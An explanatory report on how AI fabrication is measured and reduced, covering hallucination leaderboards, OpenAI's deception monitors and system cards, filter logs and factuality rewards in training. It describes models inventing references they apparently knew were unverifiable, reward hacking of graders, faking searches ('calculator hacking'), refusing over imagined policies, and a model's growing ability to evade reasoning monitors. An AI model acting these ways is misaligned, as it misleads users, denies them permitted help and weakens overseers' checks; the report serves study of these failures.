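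A low rate doesn't mean a model is useful, either. On a later copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A model can reach that rate by declining to answer nearly every question it can't answer correctly, even if it can answer very few.

Some of the wrong answers are not fabrications. Under the grader's instructions, "1.5" is incorrect when the right software version is "1.5.0". A model may also repeat a false statement that it learned from a real web page. The 86% is therefore best read as measuring how readily GPT-5.5 answers when it should abstain, which is a large part of the tendency to fabricate.

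OpenAI's results are compatible with this test's because they cover claims in long answers to ordinary users, while the test covers hard questions with one short answer. The contrast shows only that a model can improve in conversation and still guess often on a closed-book test. It can't show how much of the difference comes from browsing, and it is even weaker evidence about filters, because browsing is not a post-generation filter.

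### The newest models

On that later leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September 2026, had a net score of 44, more than twice GPT-5.5's. Its accuracy was outside the top three, so it can't have been much above 65%, the third-highest accuracy. It therefore answered at most about 21% of all questions incorrectly, and its hallucination rate was at most about 60%. It appears to guess less than GPT-5.5 on this test.

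In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so scores on the new version aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts three models at the top of its net ranking, two of which show how differently high scores can arise:

| | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
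| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

These shares are estimates from the published scores. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but it gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of 4%. Its net score isn't in the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

Even this test may not always measure one model alone. The leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 with "Default Fallback", and an earlier entry for Claude Fable 5 names Opus 4.8 as the fallback. This suggests that another model answered some of the questions. If so, the score reflects both models' answers.

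Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card provides "barely any details about the evaluation" on Astra's own hallucination benchmark and leaves out the number of test items (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay*, 2026).

### Tests with the safeguards off

OpenAI already tests the model separately from the product when it checks for disallowed content, such as harassment or graphic violence. ChatGPT has safeguards outside the model that can stop some of this material from reaching users, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that the company runs these tests "without system-level safeguards, to ensure the model's underlying behavior meets our safety bar". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the company also left out production safeguards when it first tested Astra's ability to turn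 known software flaws into working attacks.

The same reasoning applies to fabrication. If a safeguard fails or a customer uses the model without it, users depend on the model's own behavior. But the hallucination section of the GPT-5.5 Instant card doesn't specify whether browsing or any other aid was on. It also doesn't mention a post-generation filter, so readers can't tell whether there was one to switch off.

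OpenAI came closer to measuring fabrication this way in the main GPT-5.5 card. To estimate how often GPT-5.5 produces disallowed content, it took ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4, removed identifying details and had GPT-5.5 write a new last answer. An automatic labeler then classified the new answers. OpenAI says this measures only the model's behavior, and it expects lower rates in the product, where other safeguards apply.

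OpenAI also used representative ChatGPT prompts to look for deceptive behavior, including "fabricated facts". The estimated rate of fabricated facts rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details from the conversations caused false positives, possibly affecting the two models differently. For example, a labeler might treat a correct name as invented because the conversation no longer contains it. OpenAI also compared GPT-5.4's original answers with new ones from the same model, and the rates differed, which shows that the method adds bias. OpenAI does therefore try to measure fabrication in the model alone, but the result is too uncertain to show whether GPT-5.5 fabricates more than GPT-5.4.

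Another approach is to test models with a broken tool. OpenAI asked its models questions that required browsing, but made the browsing tool return errors. The honest response would be to report that the lookup had failed. o3 gave a deceptive answer 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11%. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports rates of 9.4% for GPT-5.1 and 9.1% for GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5.1 when OpenAI asked about an image without including it. If the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 answered anyway 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. With looser instructions, GPT-5.2 answered 54% of the time. In real ChatGPT traffic, however, deception, which includes invented facts and citations, fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, based on monitoring of the models' reasoning.

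### The same prompts with the filter on and off

None of these tests compares a model's drafts with what a filter delivers. A developer could do so with the following experiment:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts, including some on topics that the filter doesn't cover, and keep it out of the training data.
2. Have each model version answer every prompt several times, with the same search tools and settings, and save each draft before the filter acts.
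3. Run one fixed version of the filter on all the drafts, and save the results.
4. Have graders who don't know the model version or the condition check the drafts and the filtered answers for fabrications.
5. Repeat the whole comparison with browsing off.

With an external filter, the same draft can supply both the filtered and unfiltered answers. This takes less compute than generating new answers and removes random differences between runs. A correction loop such as urlhealth needs separate runs because a model that can call a checker may write differently from the start.

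The graders should use different evidence than the filter uses, or they may miss the same fabrications it does. People should therefore check at least a sample against sources the filter can't access.

Comparing an old version of the model with a new one could then give several results:

| Fabrications in the drafts | Fabrications delivered | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall | The model fabricates less, and users benefit |
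| Fall | Stay the same | The remaining fabrications are harder for the filter to catch |
| Rise | Stay the same | The filter is hiding a worse model |
| Rise | Rise | The filter can't make up for the worse model |

If the developer also updates the filter, it should run the old and new filters on both sets of drafts. Otherwise a better filter could look like a better model. Comparing the drafts still wouldn't show why they changed. The model might have more knowledge, for example, or it might have been trained on a checker's verdicts.

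A developer needs about 11,000 checked claims from each version to distinguish a fabrication rate of 2% from one of 1.5% by the usual statistical standards, and more if errors cluster in the same answers. Checking that many by hand is expensive, but an automatic grader could do most of the checking if people first measured its recall and false-alarm rate on the same kinds of claim.

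## What records of caught fabrications reveal: OpenAI's monitor on o1

Comparing a model's drafts with its filtered answers requires checking thousands of claims. A filter log takes less work to collect because it builds up as the product runs. In 2024 OpenAI published an early count of fabrications, sorted into categories. It used a *monitor*, which flagged answers but didn't correct them.

The monitor was GPT-4o with instructions to look for deception by o1, OpenAI's first series of models that reason step by step before answering. It read each answer together with the model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*. The prompts were synthetic imitations of ChatGPT conversations. In the system card for o1, published in December, OpenAI (2024) reported that the monitor flagged 180 of 102,443 responses (0.17%):

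| Category | Responses | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated policies | 91 | The model imagined a rule against helping and withheld an answer |
| Intentional hallucinations | 43 | The model made something up, and its reasoning suggested awareness of this |
| Other | 46 | Mostly harmless, such as defining a different word from the one the user may have meant |

A citation checker would miss the largest category of fabrications. In one case, a user wanted a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. The model reasoned that universities treat AI-written applications as cheating, imagined a rule against helping, and refused without mentioning the rule in its answer.

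### An invented paper on X-ray optics

The 43 intentional hallucinations mostly came from requests for articles, websites or books, which the model couldn't look up because it had no search. In the example OpenAI printed, a user who had been discussing different kinds of detectors asked for papers on the problem. In its reasoning, the model listed the topics to cover and then four references. The first was "X-ray optics: Focusing and collimation techniques for synchrotron radiation", by Souza and Santos, in the *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation*, volume 25, issue 3, pages 693–702, with a sentence about what the paper discusses.

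The journal is real, and its volume 25 appeared in 2018, the year given in the reference. OpenAI couldn't find the paper in what it called a "quick search" and concluded that the reference may be a hallucination. A lookup by title, like CiteCheck's, would probably have flagged it too.

A lookup can't show whether the model knew it was inventing the paper. OpenAI says the reasoning suggests that the model knew it could not find references. But the printed excerpt omits parts of the reasoning, and the rest contains no statement that the model couldn't find references, so readers can't check OpenAI's claim from the excerpt.

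OpenAI (2024) described a clearer example in an earlier version of the card, from September. A user asked for more references about brownies, and the model reasoned that it "cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". It then gave twelve references with links and summaries, none of which OpenAI considered real.

### 389 cases in September, 43 in December

The September card covers the same number of responses, 102,443, but its results are very different:

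| | September 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 811 (0.79%) | 180 (0.17%) |
| Intentional hallucinations | 389 (0.38%) | 43 (0.04%) |
| Unintentional hallucinations | 183 (0.18%) | no such category |
| Hallucinated policies | no such category | 91 (0.09%) |

It is unclear whether the ninefold drop in intentional hallucinations reflects an improvement from o1-preview, the early version of the model, to the finished o1. The December card reports the later results as o1's but also states that the responses came from o1-preview. If that statement was left over from the September text, the model may have improved. If it is correct, OpenAI ran the same model twice, and the drop must have another cause, such as a change in the monitor or the categories.

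In the September figures, 389 of the 572 flagged hallucinations were intentional, but this also doesn't show that most of o1-preview's fabrications were. The monitor was built to detect deception, so it was more likely to flag an invention if the reasoning contained signs of awareness, and unlikely to flag a confident mistake. o1-preview hallucinated 44% of the time on SimpleQA, whose questions are much harder than typical prompts.

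The low percentages are also misleading because most prompts don't ask for references. If 1 in 100 did, the 43 cases would be 0.04% of all responses but about 4% of responses to those prompts.

### What 92% accuracy leaves open

OpenAI tested the monitor on a small set of deceptive and honest o1-preview responses, and it classified 92% of them correctly. Accuracy combines recall and the false-alarm rate in proportions that depend on how many of the examples are deceptive. OpenAI doesn't give that number or the size of the set. With 100 examples, all of these results would be 92% accurate:

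| Deceptive examples | Caught | Honest examples flagged | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 0 | 84% | 0% |
| 50 | 50 | 8 | 100% | 16% |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 20% | 0% |

In the last case, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate.

The false-alarm rate on the synthetic prompts must have been far below 16%, because that rate would have produced more than 16,000 flags. Even if all 180 flags were mistakes, the rate was only about 0.2%. But recall can't be inferred from the number of flags. Assuming all 43 flagged intentional hallucinations were genuine, the responses contained about 51 if the monitor caught 84% of them and about 215 if it caught 20%.

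The monitor's 92% accuracy was measured on only 100 examples, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 85% to 96%. The deception in the test set may also have been more obvious than deception in the model's ordinary answers.

### Did the model know its links were false?

OpenAI found it encouraging that the only deception the monitor caught was aimed at satisfying the user's request. Critics replied that inventing references doesn't satisfy a request for them, because the user wants real ones. One critic put the question to o1 and got a similar answer, that users expect working links.

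One hypothesis is that training taught o1 to write plausible links:

1. Some training prompts ask for sources.
2. Another AI model grades the answers but can't open the links.
3. The grader doesn't see the reasoning, so it can't penalize a plan to make something up.
4. A plausible invented link therefore earns as much reward as a real one, and the model learns to aim for plausibility.

If this is right, o1 should behave the same way wherever its grader can't distinguish a good answer from a convincing one. In mathematics, o1 produced "proofs" of both a statement and its opposite, which weakly supports this prediction. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1's training to settle this. But in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI described the general mechanism, in which models learn to "trick" fallible graders even when their reasoning shows uncertainty, because doing so earns a high reward.

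The main objection is that the model may not have known the links were false. Models memorize many web addresses in training, so a model that can't open a page may still know its address. The first brownie link led to Sally's Baking Addiction, a real website with many brownie recipes, and GPT-4o treated the link as genuine when someone asked about it. "Plausible" can also mean "reasonable" rather than "fake". However, the model's reasoning also mentioned "actual or plausible links", which suggests that it distinguished between the two.

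Others think the model was just guessing. Web addresses start predictably but end in details that are hard to remember, and a model that has started writing one tends to finish it. This could explain the false links, but not why the model planned them in its reasoning.

o1's reasoning in the brownie example best fits a model that didn't know whether its links were real and offered them anyway. Even if it didn't know they were false, the user still needed a warning. A developer could test this by showing the model each link in a new conversation and asking whether it is real. If the model rejected links it had offered, it probably had the knowledge to avoid them. If it accepted them, the problem would look more like faulty memory, which search could fix.

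### Deception monitoring after o1

OpenAI later applied similar monitors to conversations from real users. The table lists the share of responses they flagged as deceptive:

| System card | Material | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Synthetic prompts, o1 | 0.17% |
| August 2025 | Representative ChatGPT conversations, o3 | 4.8% |
| August 2025 | Representative ChatGPT conversations, gpt-5-thinking | 2.1% |
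| December 2025 | ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5.1 | 7.7% |
| December 2025 | ChatGPT traffic before full release, GPT-5.2 | 1.6% |

The prompts, monitors and definitions all changed between the o1 and o3 measurements, so the rise from 0.17% to 4.8% doesn't mean that o3 was 28 times as deceptive as o1. Comparisons within one system card are safer, but even these cover much more than fabricated citations. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI also counted overconfident answers, false claims about what tools had returned, and promises to keep working in the background.

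For GPT-5, OpenAI reported the monitor's precision (81%) and recall (84%) separately, which is more useful than a single accuracy figure. The precision may not apply to ChatGPT traffic, where the share of deceptive conversations may differ. OpenAI also sorted the flagged responses into categories, and gpt-5-thinking did better than o3 in all but one, in which the model decided not to cite sources despite being told to. Many of those cases had no relevant source to cite, so some of the responses flagged as deceptive may have been better than an invented citation.

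The large drop from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 may also have little to do with invented facts. Jayjader, a forum user, quotes a passage in which OpenAI describes "calculator hacking". A training bug had rewarded superficial use of the web tool, so GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had searched. If the quotation is accurate, this made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behavior at release, so fixing the bug could account for much of the drop even if the model invented citations as often as before.

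OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behavior as its own category, "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". OpenAI estimated its frequency before release by having the new model answer old conversations, a method it later used for GPT-5.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares such estimates with what happened after release, using the same automatic graders for both. The comparison covers about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehavior.

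When the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. But it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the real product, especially in how tools behaved. OpenAI considers traditional tests better than this method for rare but severe failures.

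User complaints are another record, and they can include errors that a filter missed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same kind of user-flagged conversations as the GPT-5.5 card, and also measures whether the new model repeats the reported error. Astra was significantly less likely to do so than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But users can report only the errors they notice, and they may not notice a convincing invented paper.

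Monitoring that relies on a model's reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and more able to control what it writes there. The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes mostly from tests in which it was told to try. Still, fewer signs of intentional fabrication in a newer model could mean that it knowingly fabricates less often or that its reasoning reveals less.

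### What a filter log should hold

A log entry needs enough detail for someone to check the filter's decision later. If a product had caught the X-ray reference, its entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Original item | The complete reference to Souza and Santos, exactly as the model wrote it |
| Verdict | Not found |
| Evidence | No close title match in Crossref or OpenAlex, with the search date |
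| Model version and settings | o1, search off |
| Filter version | Reference checker 2.1, title cut-off 0.9 |
| Topic and type of request | X-ray instruments, user asked for papers |
| Action taken | Deleted the reference and asked the model for another |
| Repeat attempt | Model proposed the same reference again in the next draft |

A product that rewrites an answer may save only the corrected version, so the original item is the easiest part of the record to lose. Recording the evidence allows a reviewer to tell an invented paper from a real one that the indexes lack. Recording the model and filter versions would prevent the confusion over o1 and o1-preview. Records of repeat attempts show whether a model responds to the checker, which GPT-5-nano often failed to do with urlhealth.

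The log should also record how many items passed, by topic and model version. Without that count, 500 flagged references in law and 50 in chemistry could mean either that the model invents sources more often in law or that more users ask about law.

With these fields, a developer could compare versions, find the topics with the most inventions, and decide where the model needs search or more training. If the log also includes the reasoning, the developer can look for inventions that followed an expression of doubt. The output alone can't show this, because the Souza and Santos reference would look the same whether the model's reasoning treated it as real, as a guess, or as false.

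### Estimating fabrication from the flag rate

A flag rate includes false alarms and leaves out missed fabrications, but a developer can correct for both. With p, r and f standing, as before, for the model's fabrication rate, the filter's recall and its false-alarm rate, the total flag rate q is

q = pr + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f)/(r − f)

With r = 0.90 and f = 0.05, a flag rate of 13.5% means that the model fabricated 10% of its items:

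p = (0.135 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10

If a new version has a flag rate of 22%, the same formula gives a fabrication rate of 20%. Fabrication has doubled, but the flag rate has risen by only 63% because both the old and new flag rates include false alarms. Comparing only the number of flags would therefore underestimate the increase in fabrication.

The estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate, f. If f is 0.08 instead of 0.05, a flag rate of 13.5% means only 6.7% of items are fabricated. The problem gets worse as models improve. At a flag rate of 6%, the estimate is 1.2% if f is 0.05 and zero if f is 0.06. If f is above 0.06, the estimate is negative, which suggests that the assumed rate doesn't apply to these items.

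The formula is also valid only if recall stays the same between versions. Suppose a new model fabricates 15% of its items instead of 10%, but its fabrications are more convincing and recall falls from 90% to 60%. The flag rate is then 13.25%, slightly lower than before. Someone relying on the log would see a small improvement, even though the new model fabricates 1.5 times as often.

### Auditing what the filter passes

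To notice such a change, the developer has to check a random sample of the items the filter passed. Checking a sample of flagged items as well gives current estimates of recall and false alarms.

A simple random sample may be too small to find rare failures. The o1 monitor passed 102,263 responses. If OpenAI had checked 300 of them and found no intentional hallucinations, the true rate could still have been as high as 1%, or about 1,000 missed cases. It would be more efficient to sample mostly from requests for references that o1 answered without search, where the monitor found most of its cases, and then weight the results by how common such requests are.

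An audit can also test whether a filter catches unfamiliar types of failure. The GPT-5.5 card describes a test of OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents. The monitor rates misbehavior from 0 to 4. On 21 real cases that people had rated 3, it gave a rating of 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. When OpenAI removed the description of each type of misbehavior from the monitor's instructions, the monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them 3 or higher. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they could miss most serious cases of a new type. A developer could run the same test on a citation filter by removing, for example, its instructions about invented quotations.

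### Privacy and reasons not to keep records

A useful log contains parts of private conversations. It can also preserve false statements about real people, such as an invented criminal charge that the filter removed before anyone saw it. Developers can reduce these risks by storing the citation without the conversation, limiting access and deleting entries after a fixed period. They can also remove names, but that can make claims about people impossible to check. OpenAI may have had this problem when it counted GPT-5.5's fabricated facts.

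Privacy rules also affect which failures researchers can study. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business traffic (including conversations through the interface that other companies use to build products) and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. These exclusions probably leave out much professional legal and scientific work, where false citations can be especially harmful.

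Companies have commercial reasons to keep their logs private. A log with thousands of invented sources looks bad even if the filter caught all of them, and a better filter will record more. Rivals could quote the total without explaining this. Companies also have to pay for storage and human review.

The legal risk may matter more, because someone suing over a false statement could demand the log and use it to argue that the company knew its model often made such errors. A company that keeps no log has less to hand over, though destroying records once it expects a lawsuit can bring penalties. But a log can also help a company show that it looked for errors and acted on them.

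No major developer appears to publish a full log of caught fabrications. OpenAI comes closest, publishing flag rates, categories and a few examples in its system cards. Williams and colleagues report only aggregate rates. Outsiders can use these records to follow some trends, but they can't check whether a flagged reference was invented or compare the same type of failure across companies.

### Near-miss reporting in aviation

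Airlines faced a similar problem with errors that caused no harm. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction from air traffic control and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

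The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that regulates flying. Pilots, controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses. NASA removes identifying details and puts reports in a public database. The FAA generally can't use the reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

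A fabrication that a filter catches is a near miss. An independent body could collect these near misses from several developers, remove private details and publish the patterns. If one company found that its model invented cases from a particular court, others could test their models for the same problem.

A filter can record every item it checks, so its log can be used to calculate a rate of errors, which aviation reports can't provide because pilots choose whether to file them. But when a filter passes an invented paper, its log shows no sign of the error, whereas a pilot often knows about a near miss. A shared database would therefore need audit results as well as flags. It would probably also need legal protection like the FAA's, since a company's log could otherwise be used as evidence in lawsuits against it.

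## Using the checker's verdict to retrain the model: factuality rewards

A developer can use a checker's verdicts to train the model to write fewer fabrications, instead of using them to edit its answers. The usual method is *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers to a question, a checker gives each one a score, called a *reward*, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

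### Rewarding answers that nothing contradicts

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with a reward that has only two values. An answer gets 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in it, and 0 if they contradict anything. The questions came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the researchers saved up to ten web pages for each question in advance. Training then repeats four steps:

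1. The model writes eight answers to a question from memory.
2. For each answer, a search program picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
3. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, compares the whole answer with those passages and gives it a 1 or a 0.
4. The training program makes answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

If two of the eight answers get a 1, the average is 0.25, and the model shifts toward those two. If all eight contain an error, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

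The training also penalizes the model for drifting away from its original way of answering. If β is the weight of this penalty, the ideal result is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

Every error-free answer gets a reward of 1, so the probabilities of all such answers grow by the same factor. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (conference version) therefore claims that the method makes answers with errors rarer but keeps the relative frequencies of error-free answers the same. A reward with many values would also favor some error-free answers over others, which could change the model's style for no good reason.

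### The results with no checker present

In the tests, the models again answered from memory, and no filter changed what they wrote. The error rate in the first two rows of the table is the share of claims that the evidence didn't support. In the last two rows, it is the share of questions the models answered wrongly.

| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
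| Biographies | 76.2% | 45.8% | 81.9% | 46.5% |
| Varied subjects, many of them rare | 47.6% | 29.2% | 50.5% | 28.9% |
| PopQA (short factual questions) | 71.2% | 26.8% | 82.2% | 46.6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 50.0% | 28.3% | 55.1% | 37.3% |

Qwen3-8B's biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, almost entirely because the model made far fewer incorrect claims. The number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

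This is direct evidence that the models became less prone to fabricate, at least for questions like these. A good filter could have cut the old biographies down to the same 8.6 correct claims and 5 wrong ones, but with the filter off, the model would still have written about 21 wrong claims per biography.

On short questions, most of the improvement came from abstaining. These shares for Qwen3-8B follow from the published rates:

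| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA before | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA after | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA before | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA after | 44% | 28% | 28% |

The model gave up a few correct answers to avoid many wrong ones. It didn't gain knowledge. When the researchers made it guess, it got 20.6% of the PopQA questions right, compared with 20.2% before training. Most of the wrong answers would therefore return if a product instructed the model to always answer. In the main test, the researchers told the model to reply "I don't know" when unsure. The untrained model had the same instructions but rarely followed them, probably because ordinary grading rewards guessing.

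After training, Qwen3-8B scored about the same on average across ten tests of its other skills (knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions), with 62.2 compared to 61.6 before. However, the researchers stopped training if the model lost more than 10% on any of their skill tests. This rule may have helped preserve the scores, but it didn't cover skills outside the tests.

Some systems both train the model and correct its answers, which makes it harder to tell what the model itself has learned. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trained a model to correct its own hallucinations, using rewards based on a model's internal signals. It attributed 10% of the improvement to the model hallucinating less, 35% to placing corrections in the text it was still writing, and 13% to the corrections fixing errors. These add up to 58%, so they are probably percentages of the original hallucinations. If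 so, less than a fifth of the improvement came from the model becoming less prone to fabricate.

### Meta's reward for detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt at Meta to reward correct claims. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A checker that tests only whether claims are true gives this answer a high score.

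They therefore designed a reward with three parts. T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that web searches support:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × preference

The first part rewards precision and the second rewards detail. *Preference* is 1 if another language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights for the last two parts. The table shows averages over six sets of questions:

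| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision gave the least helpful answers, because it filled them with true but general statements. The researchers chose the fourth version, which has no separate reward for detail, as their main model. The "+ 1" in the first part already favors longer answers slightly, since one correct claim out of one earns 0.5 and nine out of nine earn 0.9.

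In an independent test, however, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained the same Llama model with five published methods, including Meta's, and found almost no significant improvement over the original model (*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*). Meta's method raised one combined score for biographies by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used only a tenth of Meta's training and updated only a small set of added weights, so their test doesn't refute Meta's result. They also didn't test the binary reward.

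The SimpleQA figures show that training on long answers can make a model worse at short ones. The original Llama model answered 15% of the questions wrongly and declined 81%. After training with Meta's method, it answered 53% wrongly and declined 41%. A developer who tested only biographies would not have noticed this change. The example answers that the model copied before the reward stage may be responsible, because the reward stage itself barely changed accuracy on short questions.

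### Scoring well without becoming more reliable

The Leon Wildes answer shows one way a model can get a high reward without becoming more useful. An easier way is to write less. If each claim has a 90% chance of being right, an answer with 5 claims is error-free 59% of the time, and one with 20 claims 12% of the time. If a model originally wrote both lengths equally often, ideal training with the binary reward would reduce the long answers to about 17% of the total, because it keeps the error-free answers in their original proportions and most of those were short.

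In one experiment by Chen, Asai and colleagues, a model trained with a drift penalty of 0.001 wrote brief, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this. The right penalty seems to depend on the model, because Qwen3-8B stayed helpful with 0.001 in the main run. The problem was much more extreme with FAITH, a method that Amatya and colleagues also tested. Its biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims, yet it had the highest precision of the five methods.

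Vague answers can also score well. When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for its share of supported claims, its answers became more superficial. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, whereas with the binary reward it fell only to 53.9. But their share-based reward apparently lacked the preference term that Meta designed to prevent this problem, so the result doesn't show that the binary reward is better than Meta's full reward.

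A penalty on the share of false claims has a similar weakness. If 2 of 10 claims are false, adding 10 obvious truths halves the error rate without correcting either false claim. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, weights claims so that redundant ones count for less. It also adjusts the factuality penalty according to how well the model does its medical task, so that the model can't succeed just by avoiding errors.

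### Real papers on the wrong subject

*Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a course report by Goyal, a Stanford student, measured invented references, which neither main study did. Llama 3.1 8B answered medical questions from memory and listed its sources, and a version of CheckIfExist searched for those sources. The model gained points for references that the checker found and lost twice as many for those it didn't.

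The share of references that failed the check fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. The number of references per answer hardly changed, so the model didn't improve its score by citing less. But on a question about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the model cited a study on liver enzymes before training and better-known papers on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia afterwards. The reward depended only on whether a paper exists, so a real paper on the wrong subject received the full reward.

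Part of the improvement may also come from how the checker treats DOIs. It seems to reject a real paper if the DOI beside it belongs to another one, so a model could get more references accepted by leaving out DOIs, without citing any more real papers. During training, the share of references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%. Omitting a false DOI helps the reader a little, but it doesn't reduce the number of invented papers.

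Other rewards check more than whether a cited source exists. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a research agent, tests whether each citation leads to a retrieved source, whether the source supports the claim, and whether it is relevant. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trains models to write and answer peer reviews, and penalizes answers that cite the same few sources too often.

If the grader doesn't check citations, training could make fabrication worse, as critics suspect happened with o1's links. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants and found that fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. An automatic grader given only surface features of the citations rated the assistants' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

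That fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it. Naboulsi points out that the assistants may just be better at following a request for sources, and that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle the cause. Goyal changed the reward to favor references that exist. The opposite experiment would reward citations without checking them and measure whether fabrication rises.

### Claims the checker can't settle

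A checker also has to score claims it finds no evidence for. Meta's reward treats them as false. When Amatya and colleagues compared this kind of checker with two human annotators, it was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained on its verdicts could learn to avoid true statements about obscure subjects. *FARCA* (2026) tries to reduce this risk by giving less weight to unreliable verdicts.

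The binary reward lets such claims pass, as RARR does, so training could in principle shift a model's made-up claims to poorly documented subjects. The results are somewhat reassuring because the tests counted unsupported claims as errors, and these errors still fell sharply, even on a set with many rare subjects.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show when an unverifiable answer becomes the safer bet. They asked small models whether a computer program had a bug. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input that makes the program fail, which earned r points if it worked. Or it could answer "correct", which earned b points without any check. If the model's inputs work with probability p, looking for the bug pays more on average when

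p × r > b

One model started with p = 0.735, so the reward for a working input, r, had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct", b. Most runs well below this threshold ended with the model bluffing, and no run above it did. Too large a reward for bugs also caused errors. When p × r was three times b, two models labeled about half of the correct programs buggy.

Under the binary reward, "I don't know" always earns 1, while an attempted answer earns 1 only if nothing contradicts it. Based on this reward alone, a model should abstain whenever it is less than certain. The drift penalty counteracts this incentive, which may be why Qwen3-8B lost only a few of its correct answers.

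The reward had trained the model to bluff, but in one of the simpler tasks Bottman and Oblomkov could still read the right verdict from its internal signals.

### Keeping one checker out of training

Suppose a model fabricates 100 of every 1,000 citations, and a filter catches 90 of them. The developer then trains the model against the same filter. Afterwards the model fabricates only 30, but it has learned to produce kinds that the filter misses, so the filter catches only 10. The filter's log records 89% fewer fabrications, but the number reaching users has doubled from 10 to 20.

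A separate checker can detect the problem if it doesn't share the first one's blind spots. The studies differ in how far they separated the two:

| Study | Checker in training | Checker in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Qwen3-32B looks for contradictions in saved pages | GPT-4.1 splits the answer into claims, and GPT-4.1 mini looks for support |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B splits the answer into claims and looks for support on the web | Two other models do the same |
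| Goyal | Version of CheckIfExist | The same program |

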